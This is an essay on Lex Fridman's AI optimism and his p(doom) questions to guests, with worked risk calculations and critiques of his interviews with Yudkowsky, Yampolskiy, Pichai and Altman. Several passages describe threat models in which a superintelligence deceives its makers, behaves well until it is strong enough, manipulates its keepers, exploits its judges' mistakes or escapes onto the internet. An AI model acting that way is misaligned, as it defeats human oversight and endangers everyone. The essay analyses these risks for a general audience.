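# Lex Fridman's Optimism about AI and the p(doom) Question He Puts to Guests

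## Who Lex Fridman is and why he is hopeful about AI

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that began in 2018 with a focus on artificial intelligence and now also covers history, sport, politics and other subjects. He expects a good future with AI, though he puts the chance that it will destroy human civilisation at about 10%. He has asked guests for their own estimate, known in the field as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some of those guests think catastrophe is close to certain, while others run the companies that build the most capable systems.

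### From driver research to podcasting

Fridman, who is 43, grew up in Moscow and moved with his family to the Chicago area at about 11, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. He earned all his degrees at Drexel University, where his father is a professor of plasma physics. His 2014 doctoral thesis was about how a computer or phone can recognise its user by their behaviour. In 2015 he joined MIT's AgeLab to study how people drive, and led engineers there who developed learning algorithms for semi-autonomous vehicles in collaboration with Toyota.

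Fridman became famous with a 2019 preprint, a paper that has not gone through peer review, about drivers who use Autopilot, Tesla's semi-autonomous driving system. Established research on automation supported the worry that people stop paying attention once a machine does most of the work, but Fridman reported that the Tesla drivers stayed focused. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, objected to his method and small sample and called the study "deeply flawed". The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar suggested that he should have sought peer review before press coverage. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the work, and Fridman travelled to Tesla's offices to interview him. Viewing figures for the podcast rose sharply afterwards. The study later disappeared from MIT's website, and Fridman left the AgeLab for an unpaid role in the university's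 aeronautics department. Since 2022 he has been a research scientist at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

The podcast started as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast and took its present name in 2020. Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, listed 497 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of almost two and a half hours. Fridman's YouTube channel had 5.1 million subscribers in November 2026, according to Summify's *Lex Fridman*, a page that lists and summarises his videos. AI is now one subject among many. Five of the sixteen numbered episodes on that page from January to 10 November 2026 have "AI" in the title. The latest of these, from 26 October, is about an "AI crisis in math".

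### The vocabulary of doom

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use the term for different events and time periods, so two people who both answer "10%" may disagree substantially. An existential risk is a risk, from any cause, of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

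Fridman uses the terms more loosely. In his June 2025 interview with Google's head, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he described AGI as expert human level in many of the main fields of human pursuit, and ASI as what AGI becomes, "presumably quickly", by improving itself. The speed matters for any estimate of risk, because a fast transition would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake.

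### Love, flaws and ingenuity

Fridman has often talked about companionship with AI, whereas many optimists talk first about medicine or economic growth. In 2021 he was a guest on *Huberman Lab*, the popular podcast of Stanford neurobiologist Andrew Huberman. The notes to the episode, *Dr. Lex Fridman*, describe a conversation about the capacity of humans and robots for friendship and love, and about Fridman's dream of a world in which robots guide people to be the best versions of themselves. Huberman came away taken with the idea that a machine could understand people in ways they can't understand themselves, and could teach them about themselves.

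Some of this hope comes from Fridman's work on cars. He told Huberman that Musk regards semi-autonomous driving as a stepping stone to a car that needs no human, but Fridman was interested in the partnership between person and machine. He thought there would always be many tasks that people and robots must do together, and that both would always have flaws. He considered those flaws part of what makes life beautiful, since learning happens at the edge of one's abilities. He saw the engineering problem as getting flawed humans and flawed robots to achieve more together than either could alone.

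He also described how engineers improve such machines. They release a fairly good system, collect the odd situations it handles badly, have people label what happened, retrain the system and release the new version. Anyone who has watched this process work on thousands of cars has some reason to be hopeful about technology in general. But it requires failures that people can survive and study. Fridman did not offer it as a plan for superintelligence, and it would be a poor one if people could not survive the first serious failure.

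Fridman knew of that worry in 2021, when he explained to Huberman how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learns. It plays against altered copies of itself, each slightly better than the last, until it far surpasses the human champion. David Silver, one of its creators, had told him that the team had not found a ceiling to its improvement. This is harmless in chess, but Fridman said that a similar runaway process in a domain with deeper effects on society could be terrifying. He also found it exciting "if you supervise it correctly", by which he meant making sure that the system's goals match those of human beings and their societies. His optimism therefore depended on alignment, but he gave Huberman no estimate of how likely alignment was.

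The second reason for Fridman's optimism is his trust in people. Pichai told him that a high p(doom) would itself unite humanity against the danger, and Fridman agreed at once that humans come together as a threat becomes concrete. On 31 January 2026 he released a long discussion with two machine-learning researchers, Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka. Near the end of it (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*), he considered a war between humans and machines like the one in the *Terminator* films and said, "I think humans win. I think we're too clever." He added that it was hard to explain how, then apologised for the ridiculousness. He was half joking, and the remark isn't a forecast. But his serious argument doesn't explain how humans would win either. People had time to organise against past threats once the danger was plain, and it is an open question whether they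 would have time with a superintelligence.

Fridman's hope for AI changed little between 2021 and 2026. He told Huberman in 2021 that AI is partly an attempt to understand our own minds. In 2025 he told Pichai that a series of questions and answers with an AGI might bring out truths about oneself, as great books and talks with loved ones do. In 2026 he told Lambert and Raschka that AI holds up a mirror in which people may learn what consciousness is. The word "love" has become less prominent in the show's publicity. The Apple Podcasts description of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in late 2024 listed it alongside intelligence, consciousness and power, while the 2026 description reproduced by Play Podcasts is a long list of subjects without it. This is weak evidence that his views changed, because the show had also broadened.

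Fridman's worries about AI became more specific over time. Introducing his June 2024 interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, he said that he believed the future would be good but that nobody should ignore the risks, including existential ones. By January 2026 he was talking about harm to individual people. He said that when jobs disappear at scale, each lost job means a human being who suffers, and that arguments about economic growth do not cancel that suffering. He also said that even "relatively dumb AI applied at scale" could destabilise civilisation, that superintelligent systems were a further danger, and that the "doomer take" was important to consider "a little bit". He brought up the doomer take about four minutes before the end of a conversation of almost four and a half hours, remarked that the three of them had mostly discussed the positive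 side, and asked his guests what gave them hope.

### What a 10% p(doom) means

Fridman told Pichai that p(doom) was a "ridiculous concept", explained it as the probability that AGI and then ASI might destroy all of human civilisation, and said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%." He named no period and did not explain why he chose 10% rather than 5% or 20%, so the figure is best taken as a rough report of how worried he is.

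Fridman's 10% p(doom) is consistent with his optimism. Expecting a good future means thinking it is the most likely one, and a 10% chance of destruction leaves 90% for everything else. At the end of the same interview, he said he was "really excited for the future". But the other 90% includes disappointing futures, such as one with the mass job losses that troubled him in 2026, so a low p(doom) alone does not make someone an optimist. A 10% chance is also very high for an event this severe. If destruction killed all 8 billion people now alive, a 10% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 800 million lives. Someone who accepts Fridman's figure has as much reason to make AI safety a political priority as to look forward to the future.

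### Doom with AI and doom without it

After hearing Pichai's answer, Fridman argued that people should weigh p(doom) with AI against p(doom) without it, a point he thought they too often overlook. Humans have other ways to destroy themselves, he said, and AI might save civilisation from all of them. It may make people smarter, kinder and more efficient, and it may ease the scarcity of resources that often leads to war.

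Later in the interview he hinted at how large he thinks those threats could be. He said he would first ask an AGI how many alien civilisations exist, living and dead. If there are none, he wondered if that might be because advanced intelligence needs competition to develop, competition leads to military conflict, and conflict "eventually kills everybody". He raised this as a question and did not claim to believe it. If it were true, the long-run danger without AI would be very high, which would strengthen the case for AI. But the same reasoning would apply to competition between AI companies or states, which could raise the danger from AI itself.

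Let *b* be the probability that something other than AI destroys civilisation in a world without advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds an independent 10% risk and halves the risk from everything else. Civilisation then survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − *b*/2) if people build AI, and 1 − *b* if they do not. Building AI improves the odds of survival only when 0.55*b* is greater than 0.1, which means *b* must exceed about 18%.

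| Other risks without AI (*b*) | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 32.5% |

So Fridman's argument can work with his own 10%, but only for someone who is already rather pessimistic about the world without AI. He didn't give Pichai a value for *b*.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much AI reduces other risks. *b* would need to exceed only 10% if AI removed all of them, but about 31% if it removed a quarter. If AI left them unchanged, no value of *b* would be high enough, since AI would only add a danger. AI could even make the other risks worse, as Fridman's 2026 remark about simple AI destabilising civilisation suggests.

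AI's own risk matters just as much, and some well-informed people put it far above 10%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if the companies move as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If the calculation uses 50% instead of 10%, and still assumes that AI halves the other risks, *b* must exceed 67%.

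Christiano's position also shows that a choice between AI and no AI leaves out the speed of development. He wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his argument that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence at the critical moment, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Someone who holds this view can agree with Fridman that AI may save civilisation from other threats and still want it to arrive later.

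Delaying AI would leave the other risks unreduced for longer. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that these risks come to 20% over a century, spread evenly, and that AI would halve them from the day it arrives. If AI arrives now with a 10% risk of its own, the total risk is 19%. If it arrives in ten years, the other risks come to about 11% instead of 10%. The total is then about 20% if the delay doesn't make AI safer, or about 15.5% if it halves AI's own risk to 5%. On these numbers, a ten-year delay lowers the total risk if it reduces AI's own risk from 10% to below about 9%.

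The main disagreement is over whether they would. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more than 50% likely to let people control a superintelligence, which is a reason to want more time. He also hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves during a burst of progress. If the solution has to come from systems that don't exist yet, pausing before they arrive may not be worth the years of delay.

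## Interviews with people who expect catastrophe: Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy

Two of Fridman's guests, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, are far more pessimistic than Christiano. Both think people would get only one chance to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects them to fail because they won't have time to learn how, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control one for long.

### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

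Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. His conversation with Fridman came out on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and runs for more than three hours. The page for the episode, *#368* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, lists Yudkowsky's blog post *AGI Ruin* first among the works mentioned.

Yudkowsky wrote in that post that human scientists could overcome all the difficulties he described if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he was not claiming that alignment is impossible. He worries that they will have neither. For decades most neural networks used a mathematical function called the sigmoid, until researchers found and popularised a simpler one that worked better. The delay did little harm, because a network that learns badly doesn't kill anyone. The builders of the first superintelligence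 would also use the clumsy methods of a young field, but they could not replace them after a failure.

He made the same case to Fridman. According to TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a summary of the episode, he said that if our survival had depended on the researchers of 1956 getting AI right on the first try, we would all be dead. Practising on weaker systems helps less than one might hope. A weak system can't deceive its makers effectively, but a strong one could if it wanted to, so a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

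Yudkowsky also did not expect AI to solve the problem for us, as Christiano hopes it might, because developers can train a system only on answers they can check. Anyone can confirm that 53 is the cube root of 148,877, but it is much harder to confirm that a plan for controlling a superintelligence would work. If the human judges make mistakes, a more capable system learns to exploit those mistakes instead of solving the problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that people already struggle to tell which of two experts is right, and gave his own disagreements with Christiano as an example.

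Some listeners thought this was the weakest part of his case. If humans can solve alignment, as he believes, they should be able to recognise a solution when an AI offers one, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. That objection is fair if the AI is honest, but a system whose goal is to get its plan accepted may look for one with a flaw its judges will miss. The judges would have to find that flaw while other companies kept developing their own systems.

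The last step in his argument is that an alignment failure would be deadly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans use resources and might interfere. He said that most possible goals are best satisfied by a world without people in it. An AI that ran much faster than a human brain would also have time to find security holes and manipulate its keepers while they were still working out what had happened.

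### How Fridman and Yudkowsky talked past each other

Fridman looked for hope in the training data, asking whether language models would absorb something deeply human from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. Yudkowsky called the data a shadow of humanity. He argued that learning to predict what people write teaches a system about people but does not make it a person, just as an actor can play a character without sharing the character's wishes.

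Neither of them could settle this by argument. Predicting human text doesn't guarantee human motives, but it doesn't rule them out. Yudkowsky's comparison with an alien actor assumes that the motives underneath are alien. His main evidence was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who mostly don't care about that goal. This shows that training can produce motives nobody intended, but not how often training on human writing would produce deadly ones.

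The conversation stalled on a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a very fast mind in a box, in a world of very slow aliens. Yudkowsky had to bring Fridman back to it several times. He wanted to establish how much power such a mind would have, regardless of its goals, while Fridman was at least as interested in the goals. Both matter to the risk, but a person in a box still has human values, so the exercise could show only that a superintelligence would be able to take over.

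Fridman also raised the argument that outside researchers could study GPT-4 and make it safer if they had open access to it. Yudkowsky firmly opposed this. He said that releasing such systems would use up the time left for solving alignment, and that companies shouldn't do it first even if others would eventually.

Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-4 had surprised him, which matters for the later interview with Yampolskiy. He had expected general intelligence to arrive through distinct new discoveries, but GPT-4 got close to it with what was probably the same design as its predecessor and much more computing power. Progress had been more gradual than he expected, which gives people more warning, but he feared they wouldn't use it.

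Fridman does not appear to have asked Yudkowsky for a probability, since neither TwinMind's summary nor the one in Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* includes such a question. The two men discussed what might help: more money for research into the inner workings of AI models, a halt to the largest training runs, and a crash programme to make humans smarter so that they could solve alignment. Yudkowsky thought a massive public outcry might make some of this possible. He told young people "Don't expect it to be a long life", but also to be ready to help in case he was wrong. He said that life gets its meaning from what people value and doesn't need death to be meaningful.

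Glasp recorded 1.8 million views for the video. People who already followed AI safety were glad that Fridman had given Yudkowsky so much time and such a large audience, but several complained that Fridman changed the subject whenever Yudkowsky was about to reach his main point. Others blamed Yudkowsky for assuming a lot of background knowledge and not explaining clearly enough why a harmless-sounding goal could lead an AI to seize resources. Both criticisms seem right, and a different host could help with the first. In *Foyle's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Foyle called a later interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson the best explanation of the dangers he had seen Yudkowsky give, partly because Williamson kept Yudkowsky on topic.

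### Yampolskiy and the "perpetual safety machine"

In the introduction to his June 2024 interview with Yampolskiy (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Fridman estimated that the engineers he talks to put p(doom) between 1% and 20%, and he gave Yampolskiy's as "99.99 and many more nines percent". He then opened the interview by asking for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilisation. Yampolskiy asked over what timeframe, and Fridman said a hundred years.

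Yampolskiy never gave his own figure in the conversation that followed. He replied that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers might do a good job with the next few models, but the systems would keep learning, change their own code and interact with malicious people. The safety measures would have to withstand all of this indefinitely.

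Yampolskiy said engineers can prove mathematically that a small program is safe if it doesn't change. A program that rewrites itself may lose the property they proved, and it could hide parts of its code elsewhere. The software that checks the program also needs checking, and so does whatever checks that software. He had once proposed formal proofs himself, but he came to believe that more effort could raise confidence to 99.9% or higher without ever reaching 100%.

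He thinks the remaining gap matters because such a system would act so often. At a billion decisions a second, it would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions in a century. If only one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) were wrong, it would still make about 3,000 errors. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password or credit card, but humanity can't be replaced.

This reasoning is sound only if at least one of the errors is likely to be fatal. Complex systems make mistakes all the time, and people survive nearly all of them. Yampolskiy showed that perfect safety is unattainable, but he did not rule out adequate safety.

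### What 99.99% implies about each year

If the risk of catastrophe is *r* every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. The risk over the century is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰.

| Risk each year | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 8.8% | 99.99% |
| 16.8% | 99.999999% |

A yearly risk of 1% makes catastrophe more likely than not within a lifetime, even though it might feel tolerable in any given year. This is the strength of Yampolskiy's argument. But reaching 99.99% in a century requires a yearly risk of 8.8%, and "one failure is enough" does not establish that the risk is that high. At 0.1% a year, reaching 99.99% would take about 9,200 years. Fridman's own 10%, if he meant it to cover a century, corresponds to about 0.105% a year. He and Yampolskiy could agree that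 no safety measure lasts forever and still differ more than eightyfold about the yearly risk.

Lists of p(doom) estimates in 2026 still give Yampolskiy's as a range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The extra nines add less than they seem to. Humanity's chance of survival is 100,000 times smaller at the top of the range, but the yearly risk, if spread evenly over a century, is only two and a half times larger, at 16.8% compared with 6.7%. Nobody can measure the yearly risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet well enough to tell those two figures apart.

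The yearly risk also doesn't have to stay the same. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never rise above about 2%. So Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that safety won't improve fast enough. He told Fridman that companies can make AI more capable just by spending more on computing power, but that giving an organisation like MIRI ten times as much money doesn't produce ten times as much safety. If he is right, the gap between capability and safety grows, and the yearly risk may rise. His case depends more on this claim about the pace of research than on the comparison with perpetual motion.

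### Fridman's objections

Fridman pressed Yampolskiy much harder than his reputation for gentleness would suggest, though he said about an hour in that many of his objections were devil's advocacy. He most often argued that AI improves gradually. People who use GPT-4, he said, have a good idea of what GPT-5 will be able to do, and a system doesn't jump from helping with emails to destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A model might pass human level two months into a nine-month training run, he said, and already be dangerous when testing begins.

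Fridman asked whether a model's hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude greater than its known ones. Yampolskiy compared this to meeting a savant whose ability to multiply 20-digit numbers you would discover only if you knew to ask. The comparison shows that an ability can go unnoticed, but it doesn't answer Fridman's question, because it doesn't show that a catastrophic ability would appear in a system whose other abilities seemed modest.

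Yampolskiy had a better reply when Fridman said that handing over power grids, government and the economy to AI would take a decade or two. He said a superintelligence might wait, behaving well while it gathered resources. If it ran things more safely than people did, the public would demand that it get more control, and Fridman agreed. A slow transition gives people time to study a system, but they could also become dependent on one that is deceiving them.

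Fridman called the difference between causing harm and ending civilisation "a big leap". Yampolskiy said that the damage an AI does is proportionate to its abilities. A bad spell checker misspells a word, and a system that could affect all of humanity could harm all of humanity. This is why the record of small accidents is not very reassuring, although he assumes that such a system will exist.

Fridman replied that a dramatic accident would alert people to the danger long before then, and that regulators and engineers would act. Yampolskiy thought accidents work more like vaccines, because after an AI killed 12 people, others would point out that smoking kills far more, and development would continue. Neither of them had much evidence about how the public would react. Fridman's comparison with cars supports both sides, since governments did make cars safer but also came to accept tens of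 thousands of deaths a year in the United States alone.

Fridman repeatedly expressed trust in people to find a defence, which he called "a fundamental belief", and said that AI safety felt to him like an engineering problem. Yampolskiy accepted that defenders could keep up for a while, but said the gap in intelligence would eventually be too big, because a defender has to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in.

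Fridman and Yampolskiy came closest to agreement on timing. Yampolskiy said he could accept that everything he feared would take decades instead of years, and Fridman pointed out that decades would make safety tools more realistic. The extra time is a serious problem for a forecast of near-certain doom within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that researchers had made almost no progress so far, which is a reason for pessimism but not for a 99.99% probability of doom.

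Fridman suggested, as one defence, building an AI that constantly doubts itself. Yampolskiy warned that a machine unsure whether it had recorded the interview might keep adding cameras until it had turned the whole world into cameras. Fridman replied that a machine with enough doubt would also question whether it needed so many. Yampolskiy said that such a machine might be too scared to do anything, and Fridman thought that would be better. Fridman had the stronger argument here, but neither man knew how to build such a machine.

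Fridman was less convincing when he claimed that companies were building tools and not agents, which make decisions and act on their own. He said he had seen no evidence that they were trying to build agents. Yampolskiy asked whether any of them was holding back for safety. Fridman's description fits the products of June 2024 better than those of 2026, as companies now sell AI agents. He also argued that no company would want a system it couldn't control, because it couldn't profit from one. But a company can risk losing control of a system without wanting to, especially if it fears that a rival will build one first.

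Fridman's most important objection was that most bad outcomes are not extinction. Humans might live like animals in a zoo, or drugged and content, as in *Brave New World*. Yampolskiy agreed, and distinguished extinction from "suffering risk", in which everyone wishes they were dead, and "ikigai risk" (from the Japanese word for a reason to live), in which people lose the work that gave their lives meaning. He treated these outcomes as more things to fear. Neither man remarked that they also lower the probability of extinction. If people were certain to lose control, and 60% of the futures that followed left them alive, the chance of extinction would be 40%. A figure of 99.99% is much easier to defend for "humans will no longer be in charge" than for Fridman's "AGI killing all humans".

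### Control, dictatorship and hope

Near the end, Fridman raised a danger that would remain even if Yampolskiy were wrong and AGI could be controlled. Whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else, and Fridman said he was more afraid of humans than of AI systems. Yampolskiy thought the result could be worse than any dictatorship in history, because past dictators all died and this one might not.

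Yampolskiy proposed building narrow systems that solve particular problems, such as protein folding, but not general superintelligence. He wanted a pause that would end when developers could demonstrate certain safety abilities, such as explaining and predicting everything a system does. He said that if he is right that this is impossible, the pause becomes a permanent ban. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, implies that a long enough delay could in principle let people solve the problem.

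When Fridman asked what gave him hope, Yampolskiy answered, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before." Fridman asked him to imagine looking back in a hundred years and explaining why he had been wrong. Yampolskiy suggested that a catastrophe might have stopped the production of advanced microchips, that aliens might have delivered a friendly superintelligence, or that someone might have found a safer way to build AI than neural networks. He also did not object to the idea that AI might end up only five times smarter than people, but he thought that would be enough for it to dominate them. Fridman spoke of preserving "the flame of human consciousness", but love was not a major theme for him here, as it was in his conversation with Huberman.

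### Yudkowsky's case since the interview

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discussed their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Sam Harris' *Can We Survive AI?* and explained why they believe superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. Because the book's title is conditional, a reader who accepts it completely could still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building such a system. Yudkowsky's own p(doom) is usually listed as above 95%.

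The idea that people get only one try now has a better illustration than the AI research of 1956. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares superintelligence to space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Skilled people had prepared for years and still missed a fault that appeared only under real conditions. But other probes have succeeded on their only try, so the comparison supports a high risk of failure more than certain failure.

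Anders Sandberg, an existential risk researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on that certainty in a later debate. He argued that several imperfect layers of defence might be safe enough together, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. He conceded that the defences would eventually fail. But if they hold long enough for people to find and fix some of the weaknesses, the yearly risk can fall, and the total risk over a century may stay well below 99.99%. A superintelligence that searched for the weaknesses itself would make this much harder.

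## Interviews with heads of AI companies, and the charge that they are too soft

Fridman spent most of his interview with Yampolskiy testing the case for doom. He usually spends a much smaller part of his interviews with the heads of AI companies on that risk, even though they can affect it far more than Yampolskiy can.

### Pichai's answer

Sundar Pichai, the CEO of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, was the guest on episode 471 in June 2025. About 45 minutes in, Fridman gave his own p(doom) as 10% and asked whether Pichai ever thought about the long-term threat from superintelligence and what Pichai's p(doom) was.

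Pichai answered the first question but gave no number. He said people had to think actively about the risks of AI and work very hard to harness it, and that p(doom) came up now and then in kitchen conversations at Google. Drawing on his experience as a manager, he said a large organisation could achieve almost anything if everyone in it worked towards the same goal, but that it was very hard to organise all of humanity that way. He thought a high p(doom) might unite people, because everyone would want to prevent the catastrophe. This "self-modulating aspect" made him optimistic, although he considered the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

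The transcript on the Lex Fridman Podcast site has two versions of that last remark. In the highlight that opens the episode, Pichai appears to say that his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which reverses the meaning. He probably broke off after "that doesn't mean" and began a new sentence. He then said "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" makes sense only if he had just said that the risk was high.

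Pichai, whose company builds some of the most capable AI systems, called the risk to civilisation pretty high. Fridman said the answer was "really, really, well put", but did not ask how high the risk was or what would persuade Google to slow down. He turned to the dangers of a world without AI. Pichai agreed with him about those, and they took a break after an exchange of three minutes and 14 seconds.

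### Does a high risk correct itself?

Pichai's argument separates the risk if nobody reacts from the risk that remains once people do. For the reaction to work, people have to see the danger, have enough time to respond, and act together. Suppose the underlying risk is 40%, and each of these conditions has an 80% chance of being met if the ones before it are. Even if a joint response never fails, people would prevent only 51% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, leaving a risk of about 20%, twice Fridman's own estimate. Lowering the risk to 5% would require a chance of about 96% for each condition.

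The warning may not come, because, as Yampolskiy had told Fridman a year earlier, a capable system might behave well until it was too strong to stop. People might also disagree about whether they had seen a warning. Pichai said that "we constantly move the line" of what counts as AGI, and if people can't agree on when AGI has arrived, they may not agree on when it has become dangerous.

Time could also be short. Pichai expected AGI slightly after 2030, and thought that by 2030 the world would already be dealing with the good and bad effects of dramatic progress. He also said that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less confident that people will keep up. Fortune (2025) reported in August that he saw the risks getting closer while the ability to handle them lagged behind the technology. He wrote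 a long essay on the subject in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that Amodei thinks humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that society's systems are ready for it.

Even with a clear warning and plenty of time, people would have to cooperate. Governments have done so before, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals had substitutes, and no country expected to dominate the others by producing more of them. A government may fear an AI catastrophe but fear a rival's victory even more. One commenter on *We’ve got the [molecular?] problem*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that competition between China and the western democracies could intensify as they became more aware of the stakes. If so, a high perceived risk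 could make cooperation harder, the opposite of what Pichai expects.

Just after the break, Pichai imagined the American and Chinese presidents talking through Beam, Google's lifelike video-calling system, with live translation, so that they could "make progress a bit more". Fridman said he believed in the power of leaders meeting in person. Neither connected this with p(doom), although Pichai's argument probably depends most on an agreement between those two governments.

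Pichai's argument is also a better reason to publicise a high risk than to be optimistic about it, because people will act only if they are worried. If everyone shared his confidence that humanity would rise to the moment, fewer people would see a need to do anything.

### Altman in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced more questions about risk than Pichai did. His first interview about GPT-4, episode *#367* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, came out on 25 March 2023, five days before Yudkowsky's. Fridman said in the introduction that superintelligent AI was exciting because it could free people from poverty and terrifying because it could destroy civilisation, "intentionally or unintentionally".

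Almost an hour into the interview, Fridman told Altman that Yudkowsky expected AI to kill all humans. He asked Altman to "steel man" this view, or put it in its strongest form, and to say how far he disagreed, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He did not ask for a probability. Altman said there was "some chance of that", and that people had to acknowledge it or they would not put enough effort into preventing it. Rather than make Yudkowsky's case himself, Altman recommended a blog post that he thought made it well, though he disagreed with much of it.

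Altman's approach was to release systems early, learn from the mistakes, and limit the number of problems that people must solve on the first try. Fridman said he was torn, but had often seen this approach improve people's understanding of a technology. He then raised the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which AI improves enormously within days. He said he was taking this more seriously because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised almost everyone. A fast takeoff would be a serious problem for Altman's approach, because nobody can learn from a series of releases if the decisive change takes a few days. Altman said he was very afraid of this happening. He thought the best chance of a good outcome was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, and said that OpenAI made its decisions with that in mind.

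Fridman and Altman moved on to whether GPT-4 was conscious, but Fridman later returned to "the alignment problem". He asked what might go wrong, how OpenAI would keep putting safety first while competing with other companies, and whether so much power might corrupt Altman. Altman answered "For sure" to the last question and said no one person should control the technology.

Fridman missed other chances to press Altman. Earlier in the interview, Altman had said that nobody had yet discovered how to align a "super powerful system". His company was trying to build one, so the obvious question was what it would do if it succeeded before anyone knew how to align it. Fridman instead discussed the method OpenAI was already using, in which people rate a model's answers, and gave the example of someone asking whether a dress makes them look fat.

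The main post in *We've got the [molecular?] problem*, whose author explains AI safety to the general public, contains several questions that Fridman could have asked Altman. Altman had said that OpenAI's "degree of alignment" was increasing faster than its models' capabilities, and the author wondered what a degree of alignment was and how anyone could compare the two. The author also objected that limiting the number of problems people must solve on the first try isn't enough unless the number falls to zero. Altman expected many AGIs to exist side by side, and the author doubted that such a world would be stable. The post criticized Altman's answers, though it credited him with admitting that alignment was unsolved. Listeners would have learned more if Fridman had raised these objections in the interview.

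The interview also shows how much Fridman relied on knowing people at OpenAI. When Altman asked whether the company should release GPT-4 for anyone to use and modify, Fridman said no, "because I know people at OpenAI". Altman pressed him on what that had to do with it. "Because I know they're good people," Fridman replied, though he added that those who didn't know them might worry about a few people controlling such a powerful technology.

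### Altman in 2024

Altman returned to the podcast on 18 March 2024, after OpenAI's board had fired him and he had got his job back. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman said he still did not want total control. He admitted that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. He also said governments needed to set rules, because no company should be making these decisions.

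This was an important admission because Altman had presented the non-profit's control over OpenAI as a safeguard in 2023. Fridman thanked him, called the answer "really powerful", and suggested a more positive reading in which the people still have power and the board can't have too much. He did not ask what would restrain OpenAI's leaders if the board could not.

Fridman then asked Altman whether he was afraid of losing control of the AGI itself. Altman said it was not his top worry, although it had worried him more at times and might do so again. Fridman asked why, and suggested that there was a lot of other stuff to worry about. He also asked whether they could be surprised, and Altman said of course they could. When Fridman brought up the possibility of an AI escaping onto the internet, Altman called it a "theatrical risk". He thought that a large group of smart, well-meaning safety researchers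 had become "super-hung up" on it without making much progress, and had pushed other serious risks out of the discussion.

A lack of progress on a problem doesn't make it less dangerous. Three months later, Yampolskiy gave the same lack of progress as a reason to expect doom. Altman had just said that the problem was "super hard" and that OpenAI needed to work on it, so Fridman could have asked why Altman was less worried than before. Instead, he asked why Altman didn't use capital letters in his tweets. They spent less than a minute and a half on losing control of AGI, then about three and a half minutes on capitalisation.

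### Amodei and Huang

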